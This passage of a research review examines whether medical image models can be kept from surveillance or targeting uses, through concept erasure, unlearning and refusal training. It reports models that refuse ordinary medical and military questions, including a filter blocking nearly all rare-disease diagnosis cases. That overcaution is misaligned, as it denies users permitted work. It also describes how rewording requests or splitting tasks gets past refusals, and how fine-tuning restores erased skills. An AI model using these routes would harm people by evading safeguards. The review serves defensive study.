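The ImageNet encoder did almost as well as the disease detector without ever having processed a medical image. Even an encoder with random weights preserved much of the signal. So most of the racial information in these representations probably comes from general visual features and the X-rays themselves, and very little from learning to diagnose. This is a problem for anyone hoping to remove the skill, because a user can get nearly the same result from a free, general-purpose encoder. It also makes "the model encodes race" a weaker statement than it sounds. Networks that Glocker and colleagues trained on race labels scored about 0.17 higher on average than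 the frozen disease detector.

Glocker and colleagues also trained one network on disease, sex and race together and looked for the directions along which its representations varied most. Sex lined up mainly with the first direction, disease with the second and race with the third and fourth. The method always produces perpendicular directions, so the right angles aren't evidence that the network separates these attributes. But disease and race lined up with different directions, which is encouraging because a developer might be able to remove one and leave the other, though the researchers didn't try this.

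Larger general-purpose medical encoders may carry more of this information. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares one such encoder with a network trained on a single hospital's X-rays and finds that the general encoder separated patients by sex and race more clearly. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tests a frozen general encoder with a new final layer against three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. The encoder was better at reading demographic information than the radiologists, who each had over ten years' experience.

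### Taking the information out

The main removal method is adversarial training, which sets two parts of a network against each other:

1. The encoder turns a scan into a representation.
2. One head uses the representation to diagnose disease, and training adjusts both the head and the encoder to reduce its errors.
3. A second head, the adversary, uses the same representation to guess the patient's race or age. Training adjusts the adversary to guess better.
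4. Training adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the adversary guesses worse.

If this works, the encoder keeps what the diagnosis needs and loses what the adversary was using.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly the second head's errors changed the encoder, and in which direction. They trained 125 networks for each case. In networks that detect an enlarged heart, they could reduce the racial information and make the predictions fairer with no apparent loss of accuracy. Age was harder to remove from networks that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). A new final layer added to an ordinary effusion network could estimate age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age. Pushing the error toward 13.6 lowered the network's accuracy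 on effusion.

In the largest test, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, two of them adversarial. The researchers trained each combination with 12 groups of settings, and each group from three random starts. Their aim was fairness, because a network that uses race or age as a shortcut may miss disease more often in some patients than in others.

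At the original hospital, removal worked well by this standard. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC for diagnosis, and so did a method that gives more weight to badly served groups. But when the task was to recognize healthy X-rays, the fairer networks had lower average precision, and the accuracy of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

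Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston generally diagnosed well elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new hospitals. Even so, adversarial training produced the smallest average fairness gap of the six methods across 42 combinations of collection, disease and attribute.

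That comparison included only networks whose diagnostic score in Boston was close to the best ordinary network's. So it shows that some adversarially trained networks kept their accuracy, but leaves out any run in which removal badly damaged diagnosis.

The study also leaves open most of the questions a developer worried about misuse would have. Its text doesn't report a number for how well a new classifier could still read race from the adversarially trained networks. To measure encoding in general, the team used logistic regression, a linear method that can miss information stored in a more complicated form. They didn't test whether an attacker could restore race prediction by fine-tuning the networks, and they didn't try to remove the ability to recognize individual patients.

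Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured what was left after a simpler removal. They worked with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients and six frozen encoders. For each attribute *a*, such as race, they fitted a linear prediction of the representation from the attribute and subtracted it:

*x̃* = *x* − *x̂*(*a*)

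Here *x* is the original representation and *x̂*(*a*) is the part that the attribute predicts. With two groups, removing that part is roughly the same as subtracting each group's average. They then retrained the diagnostic layer on *x̃* and measured how much its AUC fell.

Before the racial component was subtracted from the encoders' representations, a linear classifier could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.0015, averaged over ten findings such as pneumonia. Removing the component for heart failure, which the encoders represented less clearly than race, lowered it by 0.018, or twelve times as much. The strength of an attribute's association with the findings explained about half of the variation in how much its removal lowered the diagnostic AUC. Accounting for how clearly the encoders represented the attribute explained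 little more.

But a small nonlinear network could still read race from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.91, and sex with 0.97. This removal therefore fails the first test set for the polyp model, because the blocked skill isn't gone. A hospital also couldn't release it as it stands, since the subtraction uses each patient's recorded race. With a nonlinear removal method, removing race or sex again did less damage than removing any of the other three attributes tested. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether any of this holds after fine-tuning.

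The performance losses in these experiments suggest that race may be unusually easy to remove, because it had little to do with the findings. Finding faint boundaries is most of what a polyp model does, so concealed-object detection is probably more like heart failure in this respect, and there are mathematical lower bounds on the damage done by erasing correlated information. Race is also a property of the same scans that the doctor needs the model to read, whereas a forbidden targeting skill would operate on different images, such as forests or streets. An encoder that hides race in chest X-rays might still compute features that distinguish faces in photographs, but none of these removal experiments tested for this.

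### From identifying walkers to diagnosing them

Gait analysis has moved from surveillance into medicine. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of silhouettes cut out of video frames. It can work at a distance and when the face is hidden. Doctors are also interested in gait because scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, can affect how someone walks.

Doctors diagnose scoliosis when the spine's curve, usually measured on an X-ray, exceeds 10 degrees. *Text-Guided Multi-Instance Learning for Scoliosis Screening via Gait Video Analysis* (2025) describes ScoNet-MT, a network that screens for the condition using video of a person walking. It encodes the person's silhouette in each frame, combines the results over the whole walk and predicts whether the person has scoliosis. Later designs, such as the one in *Leveraging Gait Patterns as Biomarkers* (2025),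 give more weight to the most revealing parts of the walk.

Gait recognition and scoliosis screening share researchers as well as methods. The references in *Pose as Clinical Prior* (2025) credit Fan, Liang and Yu on both OpenGait, a gait-recognition project, and the study that proposed gait as a sign of scoliosis. But reusing silhouettes and a network design is only weak evidence that the two tasks use the same representations. A stronger test would be to take a network trained only to identify people, freeze its encoder and train one new layer to detect scoliosis.

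The test would also need walkers the network had never seen. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical-Prior Guided Multi-Modal Learning* that repeated clips of the same person often inflate results in this field. If one clip is in the training set and another in the test set, a network can recognize the walker and repeat the diagnosis it learned. A network built for gait recognition should be especially good at this, so a high scoliosis score may partly reflect its ability to recognize people. Accuracy figures from such datasets are therefore poor evidence that features for identifying people also help diagnose them. The team's dataset has 1,572 clips for training and 300 fully independent clips for testing.

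A medical gait model can start from a network trained to predict movement rather than to identify people. *GaitForeMer* (Endo and Poston, 2022) rates the severity of walking problems in Parkinson's disease. Endo and Poston had few clinical recordings, so they first trained a network on public data to predict how a person would move next, then trained it on patients to predict a standard severity score. A hospital that doesn't want its model to inherit the ability to identify people could prefer this kind of starting point, though a network that models movement well may still encode who is moving.

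### From research papers to surveillance patents

Surveillance technology also draws on ideas from general research, and this link is easier to trace than shared features because patents cite papers. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, later published in *Nature*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms.

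Among papers from the 1990s that were cited by any patent, 50% were cited by a surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79%. The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. Of these, 68% described extracting data about human bodies or body parts, and only 1% dealt exclusively with things other than people.

These figures show that computer-vision research is often cited in patents that contain surveillance terms. A patent can contain such a term without anyone building the product. It can also cite a paper for a general technique, such as edge detection, without using any trained network from it. Kalluri and colleagues therefore didn't measure whether medical and surveillance models share features. Their sample also covers computer vision as a whole, and they didn't test medical work separately.

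## When a shared representation can be split

Kim and colleagues subtracted information about race from chest X-ray representations with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, while subtracting information about heart failure caused a loss twelve times as large. Simple geometry shows why the loss can vary so widely, and what a developer would need to measure before removing a targeting skill from a medical model.

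### Projecting out one direction

Suppose an encoder turns each part of an image into a vector *z*, whose entries are independent across many images, with mean 0 and variance 1. A medical head computes the score *m* = *u* · *z* and a targeting head computes *t* = *v* · *z*, where *u* and *v* are weight vectors of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them, *r*, is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when the two heads compute the same score. Spider, the model that finds both polyps and camouflaged animals, is close to this setup because only the filter in its last step differs between tasks.

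To remove targeting, the developer projects out *v*, replacing *z* with

*z*′ = *z* − (*v* · *z*) *v*.

The targeting score is now zero for every image. The cost to medicine follows in four steps:

1. Split *u* into a part along *v* and a part at right angles to it: *u* = *r* *v* + √(1 − *r*²) *w*, where *w* has length one.
2. The medical score splits the same way: *m* = *r* *t* + √(1 − *r*²) (*w* · *z*).
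3. Since the coordinates are independent with equal variance, *t* and *w* · *z* are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The variance of *m* therefore divides into *r*² from *t* and 1 − *r*² from *w* · *z*.
4. The projection deletes *t* and leaves *w* · *z* alone. Nothing in *z*′ correlates with *t*, so no linear head can restore the lost part. A share 1 − *r*² of the medical signal remains linearly readable.

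| Cosine *r* | Medical signal left | Correct yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 64% |

The last column assumes that the coordinates follow a bell curve and that the medical question is whether *m* is above zero. Using the original score would give the right answer every time, and guessing would be right half the time.

In real representations, coordinates correlate and differ in scale, so the relevant *r* is the correlation between the two scores over some set of images, and it depends on which images the developer chooses. Skills also use more than one direction. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) ranks the modules of three language models by their causal effect on answers to questions about hazardous topics. The top fifth accounted for 47% to 58% of the effect, and the rest was spread over a long tail. The cosine between Spider's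 polyp and camouflage filters would be a natural first estimate of *r* for this case, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report it.

### Shared and specific parts

Suppose polyp detection and vehicle detection both rely mainly on one signal *c*, such as a break in texture, and each adds a small signal of its own. Perhaps *p* responds to the sheen of wet tissue and *q* to straight edges. If all three are independent with variance 1, the scores could be

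*m* = √0.9 *c* + √0.1 *p* and *t* = √0.9 *c* + √0.1 *q*.

The cosine between the two is 0.9. The developer can now choose what to delete:

| Deleted | Medical signal left | Targeting signal left |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, the targeting-specific part | 100% | 90% |
| *t*, the whole targeting score | 19% | 0% |
| *c*, the shared part | 10% | 10% |

Deleting *q* leaves medical skill intact but does little to impair targeting. No other deletion that fully preserves medical skill can do much better, because *m* correlates with *t*, and *m* alone is enough to predict *r*² = 81% of the variation in *t*. This limits unlearning methods that change only directions at right angles to those the retained skills use.

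Deleting *q* could look more successful in practice than in the table. If the model uses *q* to tell a truck from a boulder, its score on a vehicle test might drop sharply. But an attacker would only have to restore *q*, because the model would still have *c*.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much a shared representation helps a learner with few examples. If earlier tasks have produced a good *k*-dimensional representation, the part of the error that depends on the new task's *n* examples shrinks like *k*/*n*. For ordinary linear regression on raw inputs with *d* numbers each, it shrinks like *d*/*n*. With *k* = 10 and *d* = 10,000, the learner with the representation needs a thousandth as many examples to make that term equally small. The result assumes that one representation suits both the old tasks and the new one,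 which is still unproven for polyps and vehicles. It also covers only fitting a new head to features the encoder still computes. Rebuilding *q* inside the encoder would take more data, though presumably less than rebuilding *c* as well. Condition-number immunization aims to slow fine-tuning from such shared features.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides direct evidence that removing a capability does more damage when representations overlap more. It compares models with different amounts of overlap at the same level of forgetting. Under two unlearning methods, the damage to performance on retained data was about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the most disentangled ones. Under another method it was only 1.3 times as large, so the damage also depends on the method. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 language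 skills, one at a time, from a small Llama model. Skills that involve generating a lot of text were harder to isolate, which *SCALPEL* attributes to their reliance on broad, shared circuitry.

### What linear erasure guarantees

A developer usually has labeled examples rather than a known direction *v*. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed how to compute the best linear edit from such examples. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, works as follows:

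1. Subtract the average representation, then rescale so that all directions have the same variance and no two coordinates correlate. This creates the conditions of the worked example.
2. Find the directions in which the rescaled representation correlates with the label, and project them out. For a yes-or-no label there is only one.
3. Undo the rescaling and add the average back.

The formula is *x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺ *P* *W* (*x* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average, *W* does the rescaling, *P* projects onto the correlated directions, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling.

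Afterwards, the average representation is the same for every value of the label. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is true exactly when no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual training losses. A linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on the class's average representation, so if the averages are the same, using the image can't improve on a constant guess. LEACE changes the representation least among all linear edits with this property.

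Even the smallest possible change can substantially harm a model's performance. When the team erased gender from representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they erased parts of speech from every layer of a LLaMA language model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A polyp model relies on faint boundaries much as a language model relies on grammar, so the LLaMA result is probably the better guide to how erasure would affect a polyp model.

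The guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose one coordinate is 0 when no person is hidden in the picture and either +1 or −1, equally often, when someone is. The coordinate averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet squaring it reveals the person every time. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on face photographs, using four encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. On new photographs, linear readers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Segmentation decoders are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

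Further training can also bypass the erasure. Someone who has the weights can delete the erasure step. If the developer has folded the step into the weights, fine-tuning the earlier layers can encode the same information along other directions. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They also conjectured that blocking every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is intractable, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

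Erasure can hurt legitimate users more than attackers. He and colleagues also tested 19,237 chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to detect pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still tell who had a tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. The team then erased only the differences between patients with and without tubes *within* each diagnosis group. The linear diagnosis recovered to 0.865, and attackers did no better than they had under LEACE (0.767). Much of the original damage came from erasing what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube, which protects no one if the diagnosis is public.

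### The price of erasing a correlated label

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound that holds for any method, linear or not. Let *Y* be the wanted yes-or-no label and *A* the erased one. If a predictor's answers are statistically independent of *A*, then

error when *A* = 0 + error when *A* = 1 ≥ | P(*Y* = 1 given *A* = 0) − P(*Y* = 1 given *A* = 1) |.

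The proof is short. Independence means the predictor answers "yes" at the same rate *s* in both groups. If the true rate in a group is *a*, at least a fraction |*a* − *s*| of the answers for that group must be wrong. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between their true rates.

In the census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so the bound is 0.197. An ordinary network's errors summed to 0.275. Strong adversarial training made the rates of "yes" nearly equal for men and women, but raised the sum to 0.360. The bound is much higher for the chest-tube data, where about 88% of X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A diagnosis independent of tubes would therefore have error rates summing to at least 0.77. Nonlinear diagnosis still had an AUC of 0.897 after LEACE only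 because LEACE doesn't achieve full independence.

The theorem assumes a single pool of images with both labels defined for each image. This fits race and disease in X-rays, but polyps and hidden soldiers come from different pictures. A developer could pool them anyway, for example by combining 1,000 colonoscopy frames, half with polyps, and 1,000 forest pictures, half with soldiers. Polyps then appear in none of the 500 soldier pictures and in a third of the other 1,500 images, which gives a bound of one third. But to meet the theorem's condition, the detector would have to report polyps as often in pictures of soldiers as in everything else, and no developer wants that. The bound has no effect within either set alone, because the colonoscopy frames contain no soldiers and so no second group to compare, and the polyp rate in the forest pictures is zero whether or not a soldier is present.

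The theorem doesn't rule out a clean separation. An encoder could, in principle, recognize colonoscopy frames, compute full features for them and output the same list for any other picture. It would keep all its medical skill and encode nothing about the forest. But this would only put a gate in front of the shared features, and someone could still fine-tune the weights that detect texture breaks. The theorem covers only what can be read from a representation, not what its weights could be retrained to do.

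The result also depends on which label the developer erases. If the developer erased "this pixel belongs to a concealed object" from every image, including colonoscopy images, the erased label would coincide with the polyp label. The bound would then reach its maximum of 1, and the polyp detector could do no better than giving the same answer every time. A developer should therefore define the forget set by its setting, such as people in outdoor scenes, rather than by concealment in general.

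*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows that when the right label is inherently uncertain, as it often is in diagnosis, any representation that helps with its task also leaks information about something else. A developer therefore can't promise that a medical encoder has no other use, but may still be able to rule out one specific use.

### More features than dimensions

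A network can represent more features than its representation has coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together. A nonlinear step can suppress the small interference that remains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but they were unsure how much of it carries over to real ones.

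Having more features than coordinates doesn't by itself mean that removing one feature will do much damage to the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on the total overlap. It shows that with *d* features in *m* coordinates, the squared cosines between different features sum to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For 10,000 features in 1,000 coordinates, the bound requires a typical cosine of only about 0.03. At that cosine, by the formula 1 − *r*², projecting out one feature would remove less than 0.1% of another's signal.

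Training can place particular features much closer together, though. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Two chosen features ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions along one line in 5% of runs when they varied independently, and in as many as 48% when they rarely appeared together. Polyps and hidden vehicles never appear in the same picture, so a network trained on both might store some of their specific features this way. This is speculative, because the networks were tiny and making the two features rarely appear together also changed how often each one occurred.

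If two independent features lie close together but not on the same line, a slanted projection can delete one and keep the other exactly. This avoids the 1 − *r*² loss because the features are uncorrelated, unlike the scores in the worked example. However, Samanta and colleagues showed that the edit must stretch some direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *r*²), which is 1.02 at *r* = 0.2 and 2.3 at *r* = 0.9. This also amplifies any noise or other features along that direction.

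No linear edit can separate features that lie on exactly the same line. In models built with two such features, A and B, using LEACE to erase B reduced its detection to chance but roughly doubled the error on A. Training only B's output to stop responding to B left A unharmed, but restoring the output's saved bias, a single number, raised B's AUC from 0.50 to 0.82. When the researchers also trained the encoder, a linear classifier scored 0.51 on B, but one built from decision trees still scored 0.72. Adding a little noise reduced the tree-based classifier to chance, so the remaining information about B was fragile.

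### Looking for separable features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers must identify a trained network's features before they can find separable ones. They can identify the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To remove a skill, they look for directions that are active mainly on the forget set and reduce their activation.

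The clearest success in Shi and colleagues' survey is a method called SHIFT. Its developers trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. In a small language model, a person read the descriptions of 67 influential entries and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random entries changed nothing. The method separated gender from profession in this test, which covered one task and one unwanted cue.

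Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge have worked less well. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes earlier experiments on hazardous biology. Scaling down individual entries removed some knowledge with few side effects, but setting them to zero was ineffective, and changing several at once caused more side effects than RMU, an established unlearning method.

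Part of the problem is how sparse autoencoders learn. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, but not keeping concepts apart. Correlated concepts can therefore share an entry, and suppressing one harms the other. The paper proposes organizing the entries by concept during training, so that an image generator can stop producing cartoon dogs but still produce dogs drawn in ink. Conversely, Shi and colleagues describe an attribute that was scattered over at least ten entries, so deleting the entry labeled "vehicle" might leave most of the vehicle information in place.

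A concept can be hard to remove even when it has been located correctly. In one set of experiments in the survey, sparse autoencoders found the right parts of generated pictures, but suppressing the concept produced visible flaws in 43% to 61% of images, compared with 1% or 2% normally. Where the edit is made also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) contrasts edits applied while the model runs, which can leave unrelated inputs unaffected, with permanent changes to the weights. An edit applied only at runtime offers little protection for an open-weight model, because the original weights remain intact.

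Researchers could test the polyp case with a method already used on medical models. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) sorts the dictionary entries of a sleep model into separable ones, which respond to one group of concepts, and entangled ones, which respond to several, such as sleep stage and age. Researchers could do the same for an image encoder, using colonoscopy frames and pictures of hidden vehicles, and count the entries that respond to both. They would then have to switch entries off and measure each skill, because a concept that is easy to detect can still be impossible to remove on its own. In the brain-recording models that Shi and colleagues discuss, researchers could not suppress either age or disease without affecting the other.

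## Refusing requests without removing the skill

Language model developers mostly avoid having to separate entangled skills. They leave the capability in place and train the model to decline certain requests, or they control who can use the model and for what.

### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and refusal training comes afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two stages of refusal training.

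In the first stage, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. OpenAI produces the examples by giving a reasoning model each request with the relevant written policy and recording its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The examples omit the policy, so the model in training has to learn to apply it from memory.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and other models score them. Scores used to depend on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with a reward

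*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can earn more than a flat refusal. Yuan and colleagues compared the two rewards in otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear. On openly malicious requests its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

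This approach would be hard to copy in an image model because even a rough mask of a hidden soldier shows where he is, whereas a written answer can stay general enough to be harmless.

### One refusal signal or several

On average, a language model's representations of requests it refuses differ from those of requests it answers in a fairly consistent direction, which researchers call the refusal direction. If all subjects share the same direction, a developer who uses it to increase refusals on military topics will probably increase refusals on medical topics too.

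*Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models* (Tucker and Leon, 2026) compared the refusal directions for different areas of knowledge and concluded that there is a single universal one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

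But the 11 directions had much the same effect on behavior. When the team pushed a model's representations along any one of them, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, in nearly the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context. Sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern, in which some features were common to many categories and many others were specialized. The representations therefore contain subject-specific information, but pushing along a single direction doesn't use it.

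Controlling refusal can take more directions when the reason for refusing isn't safety. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small models. When they instructed the models to refuse every request, even harmless ones, five directions weren't enough. A hospital that tells a general model to decline everything outside medicine may be relying on refusal closer to this second kind.

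Wrongful refusals also differ from correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied one Llama model on text tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Correct refusals of harmful requests shared a direction across tasks. The directions for wrongful refusals varied from task to task, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the shared direction. Adjusting the shared direction therefore changed correct refusals more than wrongful ones, whereas a developer with an overcautious medical assistant wants to change the wrongful ones more.

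Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked which information triggers a refusal. The main experiment used OLMo-3, whose developers also released checkpoints from earlier in its training. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's representations between 42 matched pairs of requests and measured how much its decisions changed. The model's moral judgments drew on a broad set of moral features, but its refusals depended on little more than a single signal for harm. The refusal direction also formed almost entirely after the initial training. Its cosine with the nearest earlier equivalent was 0.155, compared with 0.999 for the moral features at the end of that training. In a Llama model, by contrast, refusals drew on broad moral content, and in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the reasoning could change whether the model refused.

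None of this work compared medical with military requests. But if many models resemble OLMo-3, a doctor's question about blast injuries and a soldier's question about explosives could trigger the same signal, because both mention harm.

### The same words for two purposes

A trauma surgeon and a weapons designer may both want to know how metal fragments damage tissue, and the accurate answer is the same for both. A model that receives only the text can't identify which of them is asking. It can respond to stated or implied intent, but a user can leave out their intent or lie about it.

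Yuan and colleagues show that wording can change whether a model refuses. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more sinister.

The security company Irregular found the same weakness in agents that carry out computer tasks. Its *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two prompts that ask for the same actions, in effect collecting credentials from a cloud system and deleting the logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other because of the stated intent.

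Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, the paper behind Irregular's article, propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating the content of a request. They use five ratings:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm could follow
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much it helps defenders
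- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Irregular's experts rated the credential request a moderate risk with limited defensive benefit and few legitimate users, so a strict policy would refuse both versions.

This makes decisions consistent, but it can't distinguish between two users who need the same content, so both get an answer or neither does. Irregular also concedes that rating prompts one at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking parts.

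Images reveal more about the purpose of a request than text does. A colonoscopy frame looks nothing like a photograph of a forest, even if the network uses the same features to outline an object in each. A developer can therefore restrict a polyp model to images of the colon more easily than a chatbot developer can restrict questions about wounds. But a forest photograph may not reveal the purpose of the request, because a rescue team and an infantry unit could submit the same one.

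### How often models refuse military questions

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues built what they believe is the first test of refusals on military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help, aiming for realistic, common ones that a model might treat as unsafe. The team tested 31 public models on them and sorted the responses into answers, refusals, vague deflections, admissions of ignorance and blank replies.

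Answer rates ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Differences in knowledge can't explain much of this spread, since lack of knowledge was almost never the reason given for not answering. Reasoning mode made a large difference for Grok 4.1 Fast, which answered 58.1% of the questions without it and 16.6% with it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank in 12.8% of cases, which the researchers attributed to filters that run alongside the model.

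FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military. They count these refusals as errors and hold that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate query. A developer who doesn't want its model used in combat could see the same refusals as a safeguard working. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often models refuse military questions in general, because the veterans picked questions that were likely to be refused. To score the replies, a program searched each one for phrases such as "I can't", and only replies that contained one went to a second model for classification, so an evasive reply without such a phrase would have counted as an answer.

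### How often models refuse health questions

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested wrongful refusals in medicine on a much larger scale. They started from 2,306 harmful health requests and had a language model rewrite them as harmless requests that sound similar. They kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless.

On the roughly 1,000 hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Meditron-7B, a model specialized in medicine, refused 6.9%. This set includes only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models had refused, so the average refusal rate across those models must be about a third or more. Some of the refusals may also be defensible, since a prompt could stay in the set even if three of the seven moderators flagged it.

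Eight models appear in both this test and the military one:

| Model | Military questions refused | Hard but harmless health prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 49.7% |

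The three models that refused the most military questions also refused the most health prompts, which would make sense if both kinds of refusal depended on a general signal for harm. However, all three come from OpenAI, so the pattern may reflect one company's training. GPT-4.1, by contrast, refused 87.3% of the military questions but had the lowest refusal rate of the eight models on health prompts. This suggests that a model can be strict about military topics without being as strict about medicine, but the evidence is weak because the two tests used different questions and scoring.

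Refusals are usually rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found refusal rates between 0% and 0.44%. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of them, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and the other 18 refused none.

Fable 5 did far worse on other medical material. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that it refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modeled on US medical licensing exams, and 41.5% of a sample of questions about tissue slides. On RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. The other three models had all correctly answered 83% of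 the MedQA questions that Fable 5 failed or refused, so difficulty wasn't the reason. When Fable 5 answered a MedQA question, it was right 96.6% of the time.

Most of these refusals probably came from a filter outside the model. The RareBench refusals were empty replies that the system had blocked before the model wrote anything. In another test, 39 of 305 blocked replies already contained substantial clinical reasoning. On MedQA, 92% of the refusals were for questions from the basic-science part of the exam. A filter aimed at dangerous biology could produce this pattern, although Okonkwo and colleagues didn't establish the cause. If such a filter was the cause, a restriction meant for a few dangerous requests blocked a large amount of ordinary medicine because the two share a subject.

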